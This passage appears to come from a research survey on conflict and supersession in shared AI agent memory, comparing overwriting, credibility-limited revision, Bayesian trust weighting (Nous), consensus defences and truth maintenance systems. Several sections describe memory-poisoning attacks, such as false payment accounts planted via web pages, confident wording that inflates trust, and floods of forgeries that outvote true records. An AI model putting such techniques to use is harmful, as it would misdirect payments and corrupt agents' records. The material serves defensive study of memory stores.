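These notes were general lessons about puzzles, so the result may not carry over to bank accounts. A program that replaces 4471 with 6135 in an account field loses the old number but doesn't garble the new one. The findings matter most for summaries, plans and lessons, where each update means writing the text again. For plain facts, overwriting mainly loses the history, and the PACMI experiments on agent memory found that in-place rewriting ruined answers to historical questions.

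Lost history also makes errors harder to trace. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recorded every operation in four memory systems, including Mem0, and identified which operation caused each of 160 wrong answers. The paper points out that a faulty update or deletion may do no visible harm until much later. For example, a system can store a user's preference correctly, replace it with a wrong one, and give a bad answer many sessions afterwards. Someone looking only at the final store might reasonably conclude that the system recorded the preference wrongly in the first place.

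The diagnosis is possible with a full log, but still difficult. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the complete trace of each failure and several ways of searching it. The best method found the operation at fault in 46% of cases overall. An operator who plans to keep everything and sort out mistakes later should expect many to stay unexplained.

### Which memories last nine weeks

Most tests of agent memory cover short histories, in which a system has had little time to lose anything. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, built a longer one. A program first generated a timeline of dated facts about each fictional user, and a language model then wrote the chats and emails that revealed those facts, so the right answers didn't depend on anyone's reading of the text. Six users had nine weeks of history each. Spencer tested each memory on what it held after three, six and nine weeks:

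| Memory | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of limited size, edited by a model | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| All records, searched by similarity | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Graph of facts with their sources | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Graph with an edited summary on top | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Full transcript, no memory system | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |

The edited summary beat the graph at three weeks but clearly lost to it at nine. Spencer traced the decline to the oldest material, which the summary dropped to stay within its size limit. On questions about the earliest weeks, the summary's accuracy fell from 96% to 72%, while the graph's rose from 94% to 100%. This isn't a direct test of overwriting, where newer facts replace the ones they contradict, but it shows that a store that discards text can do well in a short trial and worse in a longer one.

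Even with every record available, the similarity search's accuracy on the earliest weeks fell from 89% to 70%, because newer records on similar subjects crowded out the old ones.

The most directly relevant result on supersession comes from Spencer, who asked a model what facts used to be and compared two ways of showing it the history. One kept each old value as a separate, dated version linked to the new one, much as Zep does. The other wrote the old value into the current record in prose, such as "account 6135 since 1 May, previously 4471". The model got 79 of 81 answers right with the prose version and 72 with the linked versions. Spencer attributes this to linked versions putting outdated values back in front of the model. The gap is only seven answers, but it suggests keeping the old records in the archive and adding a short note of what changed to the current record.

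Supersession can also retire the wrong record. In one of Spencer's cases, a model had filed a permanent allergy under the user's general state of health, and a record of a passing cold then superseded it. The allergy would still be in the archive, but an agent that looked up the user's health would find only the cold.

The systems in this comparison differ in many ways besides what they keep. Spencer also has a stake in the result, because he has released the graph with the summary on top as an open-source library. That system beat the full transcript under the original marker, but when a model from another company re-marked the answers, the transcript came out slightly ahead at week nine. The graph overtook the edited summary under both markers.

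### A live test of supersession

The MemClaw study by Margalit and colleagues is a rare measurement of supersession in a working commercial service. The authors include MemClaw's makers, and they acknowledge that this is an evaluation of their own product with no rival for comparison. They do report results that embarrass it. They set out to measure four kinds of failure:

- Unauthorised leakage, where an agent retrieves a record it has no right to see.
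- Stale propagation, where one agent changes a record and others go on reading the old version.
- Contradiction persistence, where two incompatible records both remain active.
- Provenance collapse, where nobody can trace a record to its origin.

In the contradiction test, MemClaw received 200 pairs of conflicting facts, such as two different regions for the same server. It accepted 194 of the 400 writes and rejected 206. It accepted both facts in only 90 pairs, and in each of these the newer record superseded the older one, usually within about six seconds. Searches for active records never returned both values.

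The rejections came from MemClaw's near-duplicate filter, which runs before the conflict detector. Margalit and colleagues admit that repetitive wording in their test data caused some of the rejections, and they don't know how many. They propose running the conflict detector first whenever a write names its subject, field and value, so that the filter doesn't block genuine corrections.

The detector also runs only on fields that MemClaw treats as having a single value. An early version of the test found no conflicts partly because the field it used wasn't one of them. This is a practical case of the one-account rule from the supplier example.

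A perfect score here means that the newer record won every time. The researchers didn't examine whether it deserved to.

The results on access were worse. The researchers set up four groups of six agents, all belonging to one customer, and had each group store secrets that outsiders shouldn't see. Searches that should have found nothing returned a secret in 72 of 164 attempts (44%). An agent with low privileges also obtained another group's record by requesting it directly by ID, because the service identified the agent correctly but didn't use that identity to decide whether to grant access. The makers fixed this the next day, and in a retest all 36 such requests failed. The retest covered only direct requests, so it doesn't change the leak rate for searches.

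A separate test checked whether new records reach the agents that need them. Agents in the writer's group found the record in 117 of 120 searches, typically within a second of the write. Agents outside the group found it in none of 80 searches, which seems inconsistent with the 72 leaks.

MemClaw did best at preserving the links between records. The researchers stored 50 chains of four records each: an observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a check that the fix had worked. They could follow every chain back to its start and identify the right writer at each step, at about 0.3 seconds a step. Earlier runs had lost parts of chains by exceeding the service's limit of ten writes a second, so the researchers had to slow their writes. The test program also supplied every link itself, so the result shows that a store can preserve the justifications it is given, but agents still have to record them.

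### The costs of keeping everything

A store that never discards anything keeps growing. Chhikara and colleagues, who have a competing system, measured Zep's memory of a LoCoMo conversation at more than 600,000 tokens, over 20 times the length of the conversation. They attribute the size to Zep saving a full summary at every point in its graph and repeating facts along the connections. Keeping superseded facts needn't take up nearly this much space, since the whole original conversation was only 26,000 tokens.

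Reading is the more persistent expense. Mem0's 2025 version used 1,764 tokens of memory per LoCoMo question, and the company reports an average of 6,956 for the version that only adds memories. The two figures may not measure quite the same things, but the increase is unsurprising. In Spencer's test, the edited summary cost the same to read at week nine as at week three, while the cost of reading the most accurate memory rose by 48%. Zhang and colleagues favour keeping raw experience but concede that agents will eventually need to condense it because it can't pile up forever.

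Old text can also mislead. An agent that searches for the supplier's account and gets three numbers is worse off than one that gets only the right number. This is the best argument for overwriting, and Zhang and colleagues' result on deletion supports it. But a store can hide superseded records from agents by default without destroying them, as MemClaw's search for active records did successfully. A payment agent would then see 6135, and an auditor could ask for the rest. This seems clearly better than overwriting for anything that might need auditing or undoing, though it probably isn't worth the extra work for a scratchpad that one agent uses for an afternoon.

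The privacy objection is harder to answer. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase personal data about them. Marking someone's old address as superseded doesn't erase it, and every retained record is one more that a fault like MemClaw's could expose. Overwriting routinely removes an old address, at least from the record that held it.

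The usual reply is to make erasure a separate operation, which an operator uses when the law or a customer requires it. Mem0 offers expiry dates and a delete command for this. Zep goes further and, when a customer deletes a message, also removes any data that it derived only from that message. But if the system wrote a summary from two conversations and the customer deletes one, the summary survives and may still contain the address.

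Overwriting doesn't close this gap either, because it misses copies such as the 4471 in B's payment plan. Finding every copy of a piece of personal data requires the same links as withdrawing conclusions after a correction. A store with good provenance can therefore erase data more thoroughly, provided that someone has built the erasure operation. Ding and colleagues found that few graph-based memories address deletion or who has the authority to rewrite a fact.

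The duty to erase a record can conflict with the need to keep it as evidence. If 9020 belongs to a named person, it is personal data, but it is also the company's proof that someone tried to divert a payment. The regulation exempts data from erasure when an organisation needs it for legal claims, so the company could probably keep it, but would have to store it where no payment agent will find it.

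## The view that the better-supported record should prevail

On this view, a store should compare the support behind each record and keep the best-supported one, even if that means rejecting the newest. AGM revision and last-write-wins, by contrast, both favour the newest record, however weak its source. Keeping all three account numbers in the archive doesn't settle which one an agent should pay.

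### Revision that may refuse its input

In the 1990s the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and others developed non-prioritised revision, in which new information gets no automatic priority over old beliefs. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) describes a simple policy of this kind, in which the reasoner ignores any input that would destabilise its beliefs. The policy drops AGM's Success postulate to protect consistency.

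Hansson and colleagues made this more precise with credibility-limited revision. The reasoner revises normally when the input is credible and otherwise changes nothing. Success is replaced by a condition called relative success, which requires the reasoner to end up either believing the input or believing exactly what it believed before.

*On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) presents a version by Booth, Fermé, Konieczny and Pino Pérez. The reasoner has a set of situations it is willing to entertain, ranked by plausibility. When it receives p, it adopts the most plausible of the situations in the set where p is true, or refuses p if there are none. AGM revision is the special case in which the set contains every possible situation, as *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) proves.

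Two conditions on acceptance matter for a shared memory:

- A reasoner that accepts a sentence also accepts anything more general. A store that would accept "the account is 6135" must accept "the account is 6135 or 9020".
- The set must include every situation that the current beliefs allow, so the reasoner accepts any input that contradicts nothing it believes.

The second condition helps whoever writes first. If the store has no number for the supplier when C reads the web page, 9020 contradicts nothing, so C can store it immediately.

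The theory also bases acceptance on what a report claims, regardless of who made it. If "the account is 9020" is credible, the store accepts it as readily from a web page as from a bank. A designer who wants to treat the two sources differently has to do so before applying the theory, and AGM's defenders leave the same gap.

*System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds a middle level of credibility. The reasoner doesn't accept an input at this level but stops believing the opposite. If C's web page had this status, the store wouldn't adopt 9020, but it would no longer rule it out, and would have to give up either 4471 or the one-account rule. That seems reasonable for a plausible letter from the supplier, but it looks like a mistake for an arbitrary web page, since anyone could then stop the company's payments by publishing a number.

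These methods concern revision, while *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) applies the idea to a world that has changed and lets the reasoner accept part of a report. Suppose a message announces that the supplier has moved offices and now uses bank account 9020. Earlier credibility-limited methods for update required the reasoner to accept or reject the whole message. With the selective method, the reasoner could accept the new office and reject the new account, choosing separately for each situation it considers possible.

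### Weighing reports by their reliability

Probability allows a store to accept a report to some degree. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, an open-source memory that keeps a probability for every candidate value of a field and updates them all with Bayes' rule. Each report comes with a reliability, r, between 0 and 1. If there are n candidate values and a report names one of them, then:

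- if the named value is the true one, the report has likelihood r;
- if any other value is true, it has likelihood (1 − r)/(n − 1).

Nous multiplies each value's old probability by the matching likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the supplier's account must be 4471, 9020 or 6135, and the store starts with equal probabilities for all three. Suppose also that the contract has a reliability of 0.9, the web page 0.2 and the registry 0.95.

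| After this report | 4471 | 9020 | 6135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Contract gives 4471 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Web page gives 9020 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Registry gives 6135 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.67 |

The web page gives the number as 9020, but that makes 4471 more likely. A source that picked among three numbers at random would be right a third of the time. The web page is right only a fifth of the time, which is worse than chance, so finding 9020 there is a reason to doubt it.

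The order of the reports makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. If C read the web page last, the store would still finish with 6135 at 0.67.

Under the formula, a report from a bad enough source lowers the odds of the value it reports, even when that value is correct. Each web page that repeats the correct number, 4471, halves its odds against each of the other two. The contract gave 4471 a lead of 18 to 1 over each, so five such pages would make it less likely than either of them. An attacker could therefore discredit a correct record by repeating it in disreputable places. A designer can prevent this by never letting r fall below 1/n, the point at which a report has no effect.

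The example also favors the registry by giving 6135 the same starting probability as its rivals. Under the published rule, a value new to Nous starts with a tiny probability, which Singh illustrates with 0.01. One registry report multiplies the odds of 6135 against each rival by 38, so if 6135 started at 0.01, one report wouldn't lift it above a rival whose probability was already more than about 0.38.

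### If the supplier changed banks

Giving 4471 a probability of 0.32 makes sense if either the contract or the registry must be mistaken. But if the supplier moved from 4471 to 6135 in May, both were correct when the agents read them. The contract is then no evidence against the registry, which on its own would give 6135 a probability of 0.95. An agent that pays only when it is at least 90% sure would hold back a legitimate payment because of an outdated contract.

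Like AGM revision, Nous's arithmetic assumes that every report describes one fixed state of affairs, which is also why it can ignore their order.

Nous partly remedies this by letting a field's probabilities drift back towards equality when no new reports arrive. If they had drifted halfway before D's check, 6135 would have reached 0.90. But the drift depends on elapsed time, not on whether the supplier has moved, so it also makes correct records more vulnerable to the next false report. Singh acknowledges that the experiments provide no evidence for or against this remedy.

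### Where the weighting helped

Weighing evidence did not help on the LoCoMo conversations. Singh replaced the Bayesian update with last-write-wins on 385 questions from three conversations. Accuracy as judged by a language model rose from 69.6 to 72.5, while a stricter score based on word overlap fell from 36.8 to 36.3. Removing a much simpler feature, a list of every value seen for a field, hurt performance more.

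Singh offers two reasons. LoCoMo contains few contradictory reports of differing quality, and Nous gave every report the same reliability, which made it follow the recent ones. A small simulation supports the second reason. With a fixed reliability, the Bayesian method scored 67.1 at predicting the current value and last-write-wins scored 73.5. When the simulation supplied each source's true reliability, the Bayesian method scored 100 and last-write-wins scored 74.3.

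Singh then had a language model estimate reliability from wording. Phrases such as "I think" lowered the estimate, and "confirmed" raised it. The test had 60 synthetic scenarios of five types. The last column below shows the results for a capable model that read every statement in order.

| Type of scenario | Most frequent value | Last-write-wins | Nous | Model reading everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
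| Stable value, noisy reports | 100 | 42 | 100 | 75 |
| Conflicting reports of differing reliability | 0 | 25 | 100 | 83 |
| Clean change | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recent change | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Truth hedged, falsehood confident | 50 | 42 | 0 | 17 |

Nous averages 100 over the first four types, and last-write-wins averages 67. This is good evidence that the mechanism works when its input is right, but Singh wrote those four types so that confident statements tended to be true. People are often confident and wrong, and the mechanism has yet to be tested on real conversations. Nous also has a smaller lead over the model that read everything, at 100 against 90.

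Singh acknowledges how much the scoring method affects the results. On the full LoCoMo benchmark, the same answers from Nous scored 60.0 with a lenient language-model judge and 32.5 on word overlap. Singh also reports that Nous leads A-MEM, an academic rival, by 39 points on questions about time, but *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same A-MEM scores under different question types. Under that labelling, which appears to be correct, the lead is about five points.

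### Keeping several candidates in view

Liao and colleagues' own system, BeliefMem, also stores several possible conclusions with their probabilities. They are worried about errors that keep an agent from finding the evidence that would correct them. For example, an agent that gets repeated timeouts from a service may record that the service has failed, stop using it, and never find out that a temporary limit caused the timeouts. BeliefMem would store both explanations and show them to the agent.

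When a new observation of strength s supports a conclusion with probability p, BeliefMem raises p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s), up to a maximum of 0.99. For example, support of strength 0.5 raises a probability of 0.7 to 0.85. The probabilities of rival conclusions don't have to add up to one.

BeliefMem handles contradiction much more crudely. When an observation supports a new conclusion over an old one, the old one's probability drops to 0.25 and the new one starts between 0.7 and 0.9, regardless of how strong the evidence for either is. In the supplier example, 4471 starts at 0.9. When C reads the web page, 9020 starts at 0.7 or more and 4471 drops to 0.25. D's check then ranks 6135 first in the same way. As long as each report supports only one number, the newest number always has the highest probability. BeliefMem therefore ranks candidates much as last-write-wins does, but it keeps the lower-ranked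 ones visible to the agent.

That visibility seems to help a lot in some settings. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, agents with BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks, against 54.0% with the best competing memory system. When the researchers kept only the most likely conclusion, the success rate fell to 28.7%. When they kept all the conclusions but hid the probabilities, the success rate was 51.8%. Keeping the alternatives therefore accounted for most of the benefit on ALFWorld, while the probabilities accounted for most of it on LoCoMo.

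Liao and colleagues also tried to correct 102 badly wrong conclusions with a random mix of true and false observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that held one conclusion at a time. But a language model estimates the strength of each observation from the text, and they say these estimates are uncalibrated. The formula also doesn't include the observation's source.

### Taking trust from the channel

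Judging a statement's reliability from its wording is risky when an attacker writes the statement. Singh phrased false statements in an authoritative style, for example by announcing that someone had confirmed and verified a change of database. Nous's extractor assigned them an average reliability of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged versions.

Singh sets r = min(provenance, content). The channel through which a report arrived sets the maximum value of r, and the report's wording can only lower it. If the maximum for web pages is 0.2, even a very confidently worded page can't score higher than that.

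In a simulation, four trusted reports established a value, and then an attacker sent false reports through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2. The table shows the attack success rate over 400 trials per cell.

| Rule | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of all reports | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Bayesian, trust taken from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
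| Bayesian, trust capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Singh gave the false reports the same trust as the true ones, the attack succeeded every time. The protection therefore comes from the trust levels, not from Bayes' rule alone.

Singh finds that the defence holds against any number of reports if the channel's trust is 0.5 or less, and fails above about 0.55. The formula implies a limit of 1/n, where n is the number of candidate values, so 0.5 is the limit only for a field with two. The supplier's account has three, which lowers the limit to one in three. A false value reported through a channel trusted at 0.4 would then gain a little support with each repetition, and eleven reports would be enough to overtake the contract. An attacker could lower the limit further by reporting invented account numbers, since each one adds to n.

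The defence also assumes that someone has assigned the right trust level to every channel, since Nous neither learns nor checks these levels. The attacks were simulations, apart from a small demonstration with a coding assistant on one repository. The defence failed when a trusted tool repeated the attacker's text under the tool's trust level.

### Learning whom to trust

If nobody can assign trust levels in advance, a store might calculate them from each agent's behaviour. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an open-source memory that does this. Successful recalls and consistent writes raise an agent's score. Contradictory writes, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity lower it by larger amounts. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete.

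In synthetic tests with 200 operations per agent, honest agents finished with an average score of 0.945 and a lone poisoner with 0.048. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations before turning malicious ended at 0.249, low enough to block it, but it could exploit the trust it had earned before its score fell that far.

A bigger problem is that contradiction counts against the writer. D's registry check contradicts A's record, so D could lose trust for being right. Under the published formula, an agent that only corrected other agents' errors and earned no credit elsewhere would lose its right to write after a little over 40 corrections. The score also rates the agent rather than the page it read, so a careful agent may lose trust because a page was unreliable.

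A later version gave each source of evidence its own score, but Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, found that all 37 sources in their own working store were still at the starting value of 0.5 after 629 observations, because every observation had received the neutral score of 0.5. They point out that neutral scores do harm, because they add weight to the estimate that a source is average. After 200 neutral scores, one genuine success moves the estimate by 0.0025, compared with 0.167 for a fresh estimate.

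Their earlier work had also announced a feature meant to make records from less trusted writers fade faster. It never took effect because the software looked for the author's name in a table that didn't have it, then defaulted to full trust for everybody. Later releases removed the cause of the stalled source scores but didn't repair the fading feature, and Bhardwaj and colleagues don't claim that any of this learning works yet. Other designers who rely on learned trust should probably also check whether any score has changed.

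### Outvoting the odd record

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares records with each other instead of using trust scores. For each request, it retrieves several related memories, four in the main tests. A language model works out what each memory on its own would imply for the request, and the system reduces that reasoning to a chain of entities and relations. It discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. It also stores the rejected chain as a lesson, which the agent consults before acting on a similar plan.

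The defence cut the success rate of a poisoning attack on a health-records agent from 100% to about 2% or less at the retrieval stage. The attacker still achieved the final goal 36% of the time in two of the four set-ups, and 13% and 6% of the time in the others. Accuracy on ordinary health-record tasks fell by 12 and 10 points in two set-ups and barely changed in the rest.

*MIND* (2026), a later paper that presents a rival defence, found that A-MemGuard gave weaker protection. With DeepSeek-V4 as the model, A-MemGuard reduced final attack success on one question-answering benchmark from 60% to 33%. It also nearly doubled the time per task on that benchmark, and raised it from 4 seconds to 44 on a second.

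Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is benign, but an attacker who can write often enough can break that assumption. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), A-MemGuard fails when an attack floods the store with consistent forgeries until they form the consensus. When there is only one record, there is nothing to compare it with, and the adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on memory formation, skips validation.

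An honest correction can also look like an outlier. A payment agent that searched the shared memory might retrieve A's record and B's plan, which both give 4471, along with 9020 and 6135. Only the old number, 4471, appears twice, and B copied it from A. A consensus check could then discard D's registry result, which is the record the agent needs.

### The cost of distrusting true corrections

Every method in this family risks rejecting true reports that come through a low-trust channel. Singh measured this by sending true corrections through a channel with a trust ceiling of 0.3. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%, ranging from 88% where conflicting reports were sparse to 21% where there were many. Singh describes the true source as underweighted, but with two or three candidate values, each true report makes the formula rate the truth as less likely, because a reliability of 0.3 is below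 1/n, where n is the number of candidates.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found an even larger loss of accuracy in Aegis, an open-source memory system that the author's company develops. Aegis ranks records by a weighted sum, mainly of similarity to the question and trust in the channel. Karunanidhi added 360 plainly worded false statements, 1.2% of the corpus, to the histories for 120 questions from LongMemEval. Accuracy fell from 85% to 30%, and the filter that screens new writes caught none of the false statements.

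The trust term as shipped made almost no difference, with accuracy at 32%. Karunanidhi attributes this to the weights, which were 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity. Trusted and untrusted channels differ by 0.7 on the trust scale, so a trusted record could beat an untrusted one only if it trailed by less than 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175 in similarity. The false statements reused the wording of the questions and led by 0.32.

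Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 widened that margin to 0.544, and accuracy under attack recovered to 48%. In a second corpus, where most of the untrusted material was harmless and none of it was needed for the answers, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. Karunanidhi then marked the evidence that contained the answers as untrusted, with no attack, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%. The ranking had excluded all of the evidence needed to answer each of the 120 questions. The agent usually answered that it didn't know.

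This matters for a shared memory because Aegis classes web pages, tool output and anything another agent wrote as untrusted. It would probably give D's registry check the same label as C's web page. Finer trust levels would help, but someone would still have to assign them correctly.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight for the trust term works in this kind of sum, since any weight strong enough to stop the attacker also shuts out honest material. Karunanidhi instead proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted channels, but hasn't built this. If those channels were allowed three of every fifteen places, a flood of false records could fill at most three, and a true correction would have a chance of reaching the agent, though the agent would still have to decide whether to believe it.

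## The view that conclusions should be withdrawn with their reasons: truth maintenance

Even after a store has accepted 6135 as the supplier's account, whether as the newest number or the best supported, agent B still plans to pay account 4471. Truth maintenance systems, programs dating from the 1970s and 1980s, address this problem by storing the reasons for each conclusion and withdrawing the conclusion when no good reason for it remains.

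The argument for withdrawing B's plan along with A's record is that nothing else in the store supports the plan. It could still turn out to be right, but a company wouldn't want to pay an invoice on that possibility alone.

### Doyle's nodes and justifications

In 1979, Jon Doyle published the truth maintenance system on which most later ones build. It runs alongside a reasoning program. Whenever the program draws a conclusion, it passes the conclusion and its reasons to Doyle's system, which works out what the program may currently believe.

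Every record has a node, and a node can have several justifications. Mason (1992), in *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, describes a justification as two lists of other nodes. A justification holds when the reasoner believes everything on the in-list and nothing on the out-list. The system labels a node IN if at least one of its justifications holds, and OUT otherwise. OUT means only that there is no current reason to believe the record, not that the record is false.

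A premise has a justification with two empty lists, so it is always IN. A justification with something on its out-list makes the node an assumption, which the reasoner may believe until it learns otherwise. A's record would work well as an assumption. The account is 4471 because the contract gives that number, unless someone finds that the number no longer holds.

Suppose the store also holds a record that the supplier wants payment in euros. The record has two separate justifications, that 4471 is a euro account and that the supplier's latest invoice is in euros.

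| Record | In-list | Out-list | Before D's check | After D's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contract gives 4471 | Empty | Empty | IN | IN |
| The account is 4471 | The contract gives 4471 | The contract's number no longer holds | IN | OUT |
| Pay the next invoice to 4471 | The account is 4471 | Empty | IN | OUT |
| The supplier wants euros | Either "the account is 4471" or "the latest invoice is in euros" | Empty | IN | IN |
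| The registry gives 6135 | Empty | Empty | Not yet written | IN |
| The contract's number no longer holds | The registry gives 6135 | Empty | OUT | IN |

The registry result from D's check is a premise, so it goes IN, and it justifies the record that the contract's number no longer holds. That record is on the out-list for A's record, which has no other justification, so A's record goes OUT. The system then follows the links forward from A's record. B's plan rested on that record alone, so the plan goes OUT. The record about euros loses one justification but keeps the other, so it stays IN and the relabelling stops there. "The contract gives 4471" also stays IN, because that is still the number in the contract.

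An OUT record keeps its text and justifications. If the bank says its registry entry was a mistake and someone withdraws D's report, the same process puts A's record and B's plan back IN, and nobody has to rewrite them. This is convenient for facts but riskier for plans, since a plan that returns after three months may concern an invoice the company has already paid.

Doyle's system also rules out circular support. Suppose another agent reads B's plan and cites it as a further reason to believe the account is 4471. The account record and the plan now support each other, and a store that only counted justifications would keep both after the contract's number was withdrawn. Doyle required every chain of support to end outside the loop, so both records go OUT.

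### Choosing which record to blame

The truth maintenance system treats each record as a symbol with no internal structure, so it can't detect that records 4471 and 6135 conflict. Mason points out that a statement and its negation can both be IN (currently believed), and the reasoner has to detect the contradiction. In a shared memory, the agents or a separate conflict detector must do this.

When the reasoner reports a contradiction, the system looks for the assumptions behind it. Earlier programs undid their most recent steps first. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) shows why this is wasteful, using a store of 100 assertions where adding a 101st exposes a contradiction. A program that works backwards withdraws the 100th, then the 99th, and so on until the conflict disappears, even if one of the first assertions caused it. Dependency-directed backtracking instead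 traces the contradiction's justifications back to the assumptions that produced it. The system picks one of these as the culprit and turns it OUT by justifying something on its out-list. It also saves the incompatible combination, called a nogood, to avoid repeating it.

In the supplier example, suppose D had recorded 6135 without adding that the contract's number no longer holds. A's record is an assumption and the registry result isn't, so the system would treat A's record as the error. But if D had also allowed for a clerical error at the bank, both numbers would rest on assumptions, and Mason describes the choice between them as arbitrary.

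AGM suggests giving up the less entrenched belief and losing as little as possible. Shapiro found in 1998 that the two research traditions had almost never cited each other, and knew of no truth maintenance system that chose which record to remove by how few others would be lost with it. In this case, that rule would keep the wrong number because B had already based a plan on it. Rejecting the contract would remove A's record and B's plan, while rejecting the registry would remove only 6135. SNeBR, a system Shapiro helped develop, shows a person the records that could be at fault, and a related program lets the user rank assertions by importance in advance.

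Out-lists can also form a loop that no labelling can satisfy. Suppose one agent trusts the contract unless the web page's number stands, another trusts the web page unless the registry's number stands, and a third trusts the registry unless the contract's number stands. If the contract's number is IN, the web page's must be OUT, so the registry's must be IN, which makes the contract's OUT. Mason warns that relabelling never ends when it meets such a loop. Three agents could easily create one in a shared memory without any of them seeing all of it.

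### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's system marks each record either IN or OUT at any one time. Johan de Kleer, who worked on programs that diagnose faulty circuits, needed to compare several incompatible explanations of the same fault. His assumption-based system, described in *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986), therefore replaces IN and OUT with a label listing the sets of assumptions under which a record holds.

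The four assumptions are that the contract is right (K), the web page is right (W), the registry is right (R) and the invoice is right (I). If the supplier has only one account, no two of K, W and R can both be true, so {K, W}, {K, R} and {W, R} are nogoods.

| Record | Label |
|---|---|
| The account is 4471 | {K} |
| The account is 9020 | {W} |
| The account is 6135 | {R} |
| Pay the next invoice to 4471 | {K} |
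| The supplier wants euros | {K} or {I} |
| Pay the next invoice to 6135 in euros | {R, I} |

The last label shows how the system calculates labels. The new plan rests on two records, "the account is 6135" and "the supplier wants euros". The system merges each set in one record's label with each set in the other's, which gives {R, K} and {R, I}. It discards {R, K} because it is a nogood. To keep labels minimal, it would also discard any set that contained a smaller one already in the label, because a record that holds under {I} also holds under {I, W}.

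A payment agent that trusts the registry and the invoice works in the context {R, I}. A record holds in that context if at least one set in its label is a subset of {R, I}. The new plan holds, but B's old plan doesn't, because {K} is not a subset of {R, I}. At the same time, an auditor who wants to know what the company would have done if it had relied on the contract can query the context {K, I}, where the old plan holds without any relabeling.

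Contradictions also affect fewer conclusions, since the conflict between K and R rules out only those that need both. Circular support needs no special handling, because two records that cite only each other never acquire a set of assumptions, and their labels stay empty.

Neither version provides a way to determine whether the registry deserves more trust than the contract. De Kleer's system can show that 6135 depends on R and 4471 on K, but someone still has to choose between R and K.

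### Paying when writing or when reading

When something changes, Doyle's system may have to relabel a long chain of records, and finding labels that satisfy every justification can take many passes. Reading is fast because each record is already labelled. But the system holds only one set of beliefs at a time, and switching to another means relabelling again.

De Kleer's system needs little computation to switch contexts but a lot to maintain the labels. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible sets of them, so even 20 assumptions give more than a million. De Kleer reports that the method is still practical with 1,000 assumptions, because it stores only the minimal sets and the minimal contradictions, and because it only has to consider a small part of the total in most problems.

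Summaries in an agent memory could be an exception. If a summary draws on 30 records and each record has two independent sources, the summary's label could need 2³⁰ sets, or about a billion. Doyle's system would store the same summary with one justification whose in-list has 30 entries.

Mason worked on a program that interpreted seismic signals to help verify a nuclear test ban. Its first version used a system much like de Kleer's. She writes that "it ran like a snail" and spent most of its computing time managing dependencies. Her team simplified the dependency records and dropped some of the optimisations, after which it ran well enough. Her general advice is that programs that need only one or a few solutions run less efficiently with machinery designed to find them all.

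Doyle's version seems the better default for an agent that pays invoices, because it needs one account number. The assumption-based version suits investigations, where someone wants to compare what follows from trusting the contract with what follows from trusting the bank. De Kleer's system is also poor at removing justifications, since this can revive old contradictions and force changes to labels throughout the store. He recommends attaching an extra assumption to any justification that might need to be removed, then contradicting that assumption when it does.

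### When several agents keep their own beliefs

In 1989, Mason and R. Johnson published the first truth maintenance system for several agents, which was based on sets of assumptions. Mason explains that this approach suits groups because an agent can explore the views of several other agents, even contradictory ones, without merging them into a single consistent view. Agents need to agree on how to identify an assumption, so that a label means the same thing to each of them, but they can disagree about which assumptions are true.

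*Multiagent truth maintenance* (Huhns and Bridgeland, 1991) instead adapts Doyle's single-verdict approach, which requires more agreement. Each agent's own beliefs must be consistent, and any data that agents share must be consistent across all of them. If A and B share the record that the account is 4471, it can't be IN for one and OUT for the other. B's private notes on how quickly the supplier answers emails only have to be consistent with B's other beliefs. When a consistent state exists, the algorithm is guaranteed only to find it or report failure.

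A third design, by Malheiro, Oliveira and Jennings, lets agents disagree about shared facts as long as each has its own justification. *Distributed Belief Revision* argues that agents with separate stores can't all agree unless the system broadcasts every relevant change. Only an agent that derived a shared fact for itself may revise it, and it then sends the new status to the others. Agents that received the fact without deriving it hold a copy.

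The wording of D's message therefore matters. If D reports only that it has no reason to believe 4471, the agents that believe that number keep it, because one agent with a reason is enough. If D reports a contradiction, they mark 4471 as false. An agent misled by a web page could get a correct number marked as false in the same way.

The agents also don't send each other their labels, so a recipient can't check which assumptions a fact depends on. Malheiro and Oliveira (1995), in *Improving Assumption based Distributed Belief Revision*, keep this rule to reduce communication, but have agents share the contradictions they find with every other agent that might need them. A fact from another agent enters the recipient's store as an assumption, without the reasons behind it.

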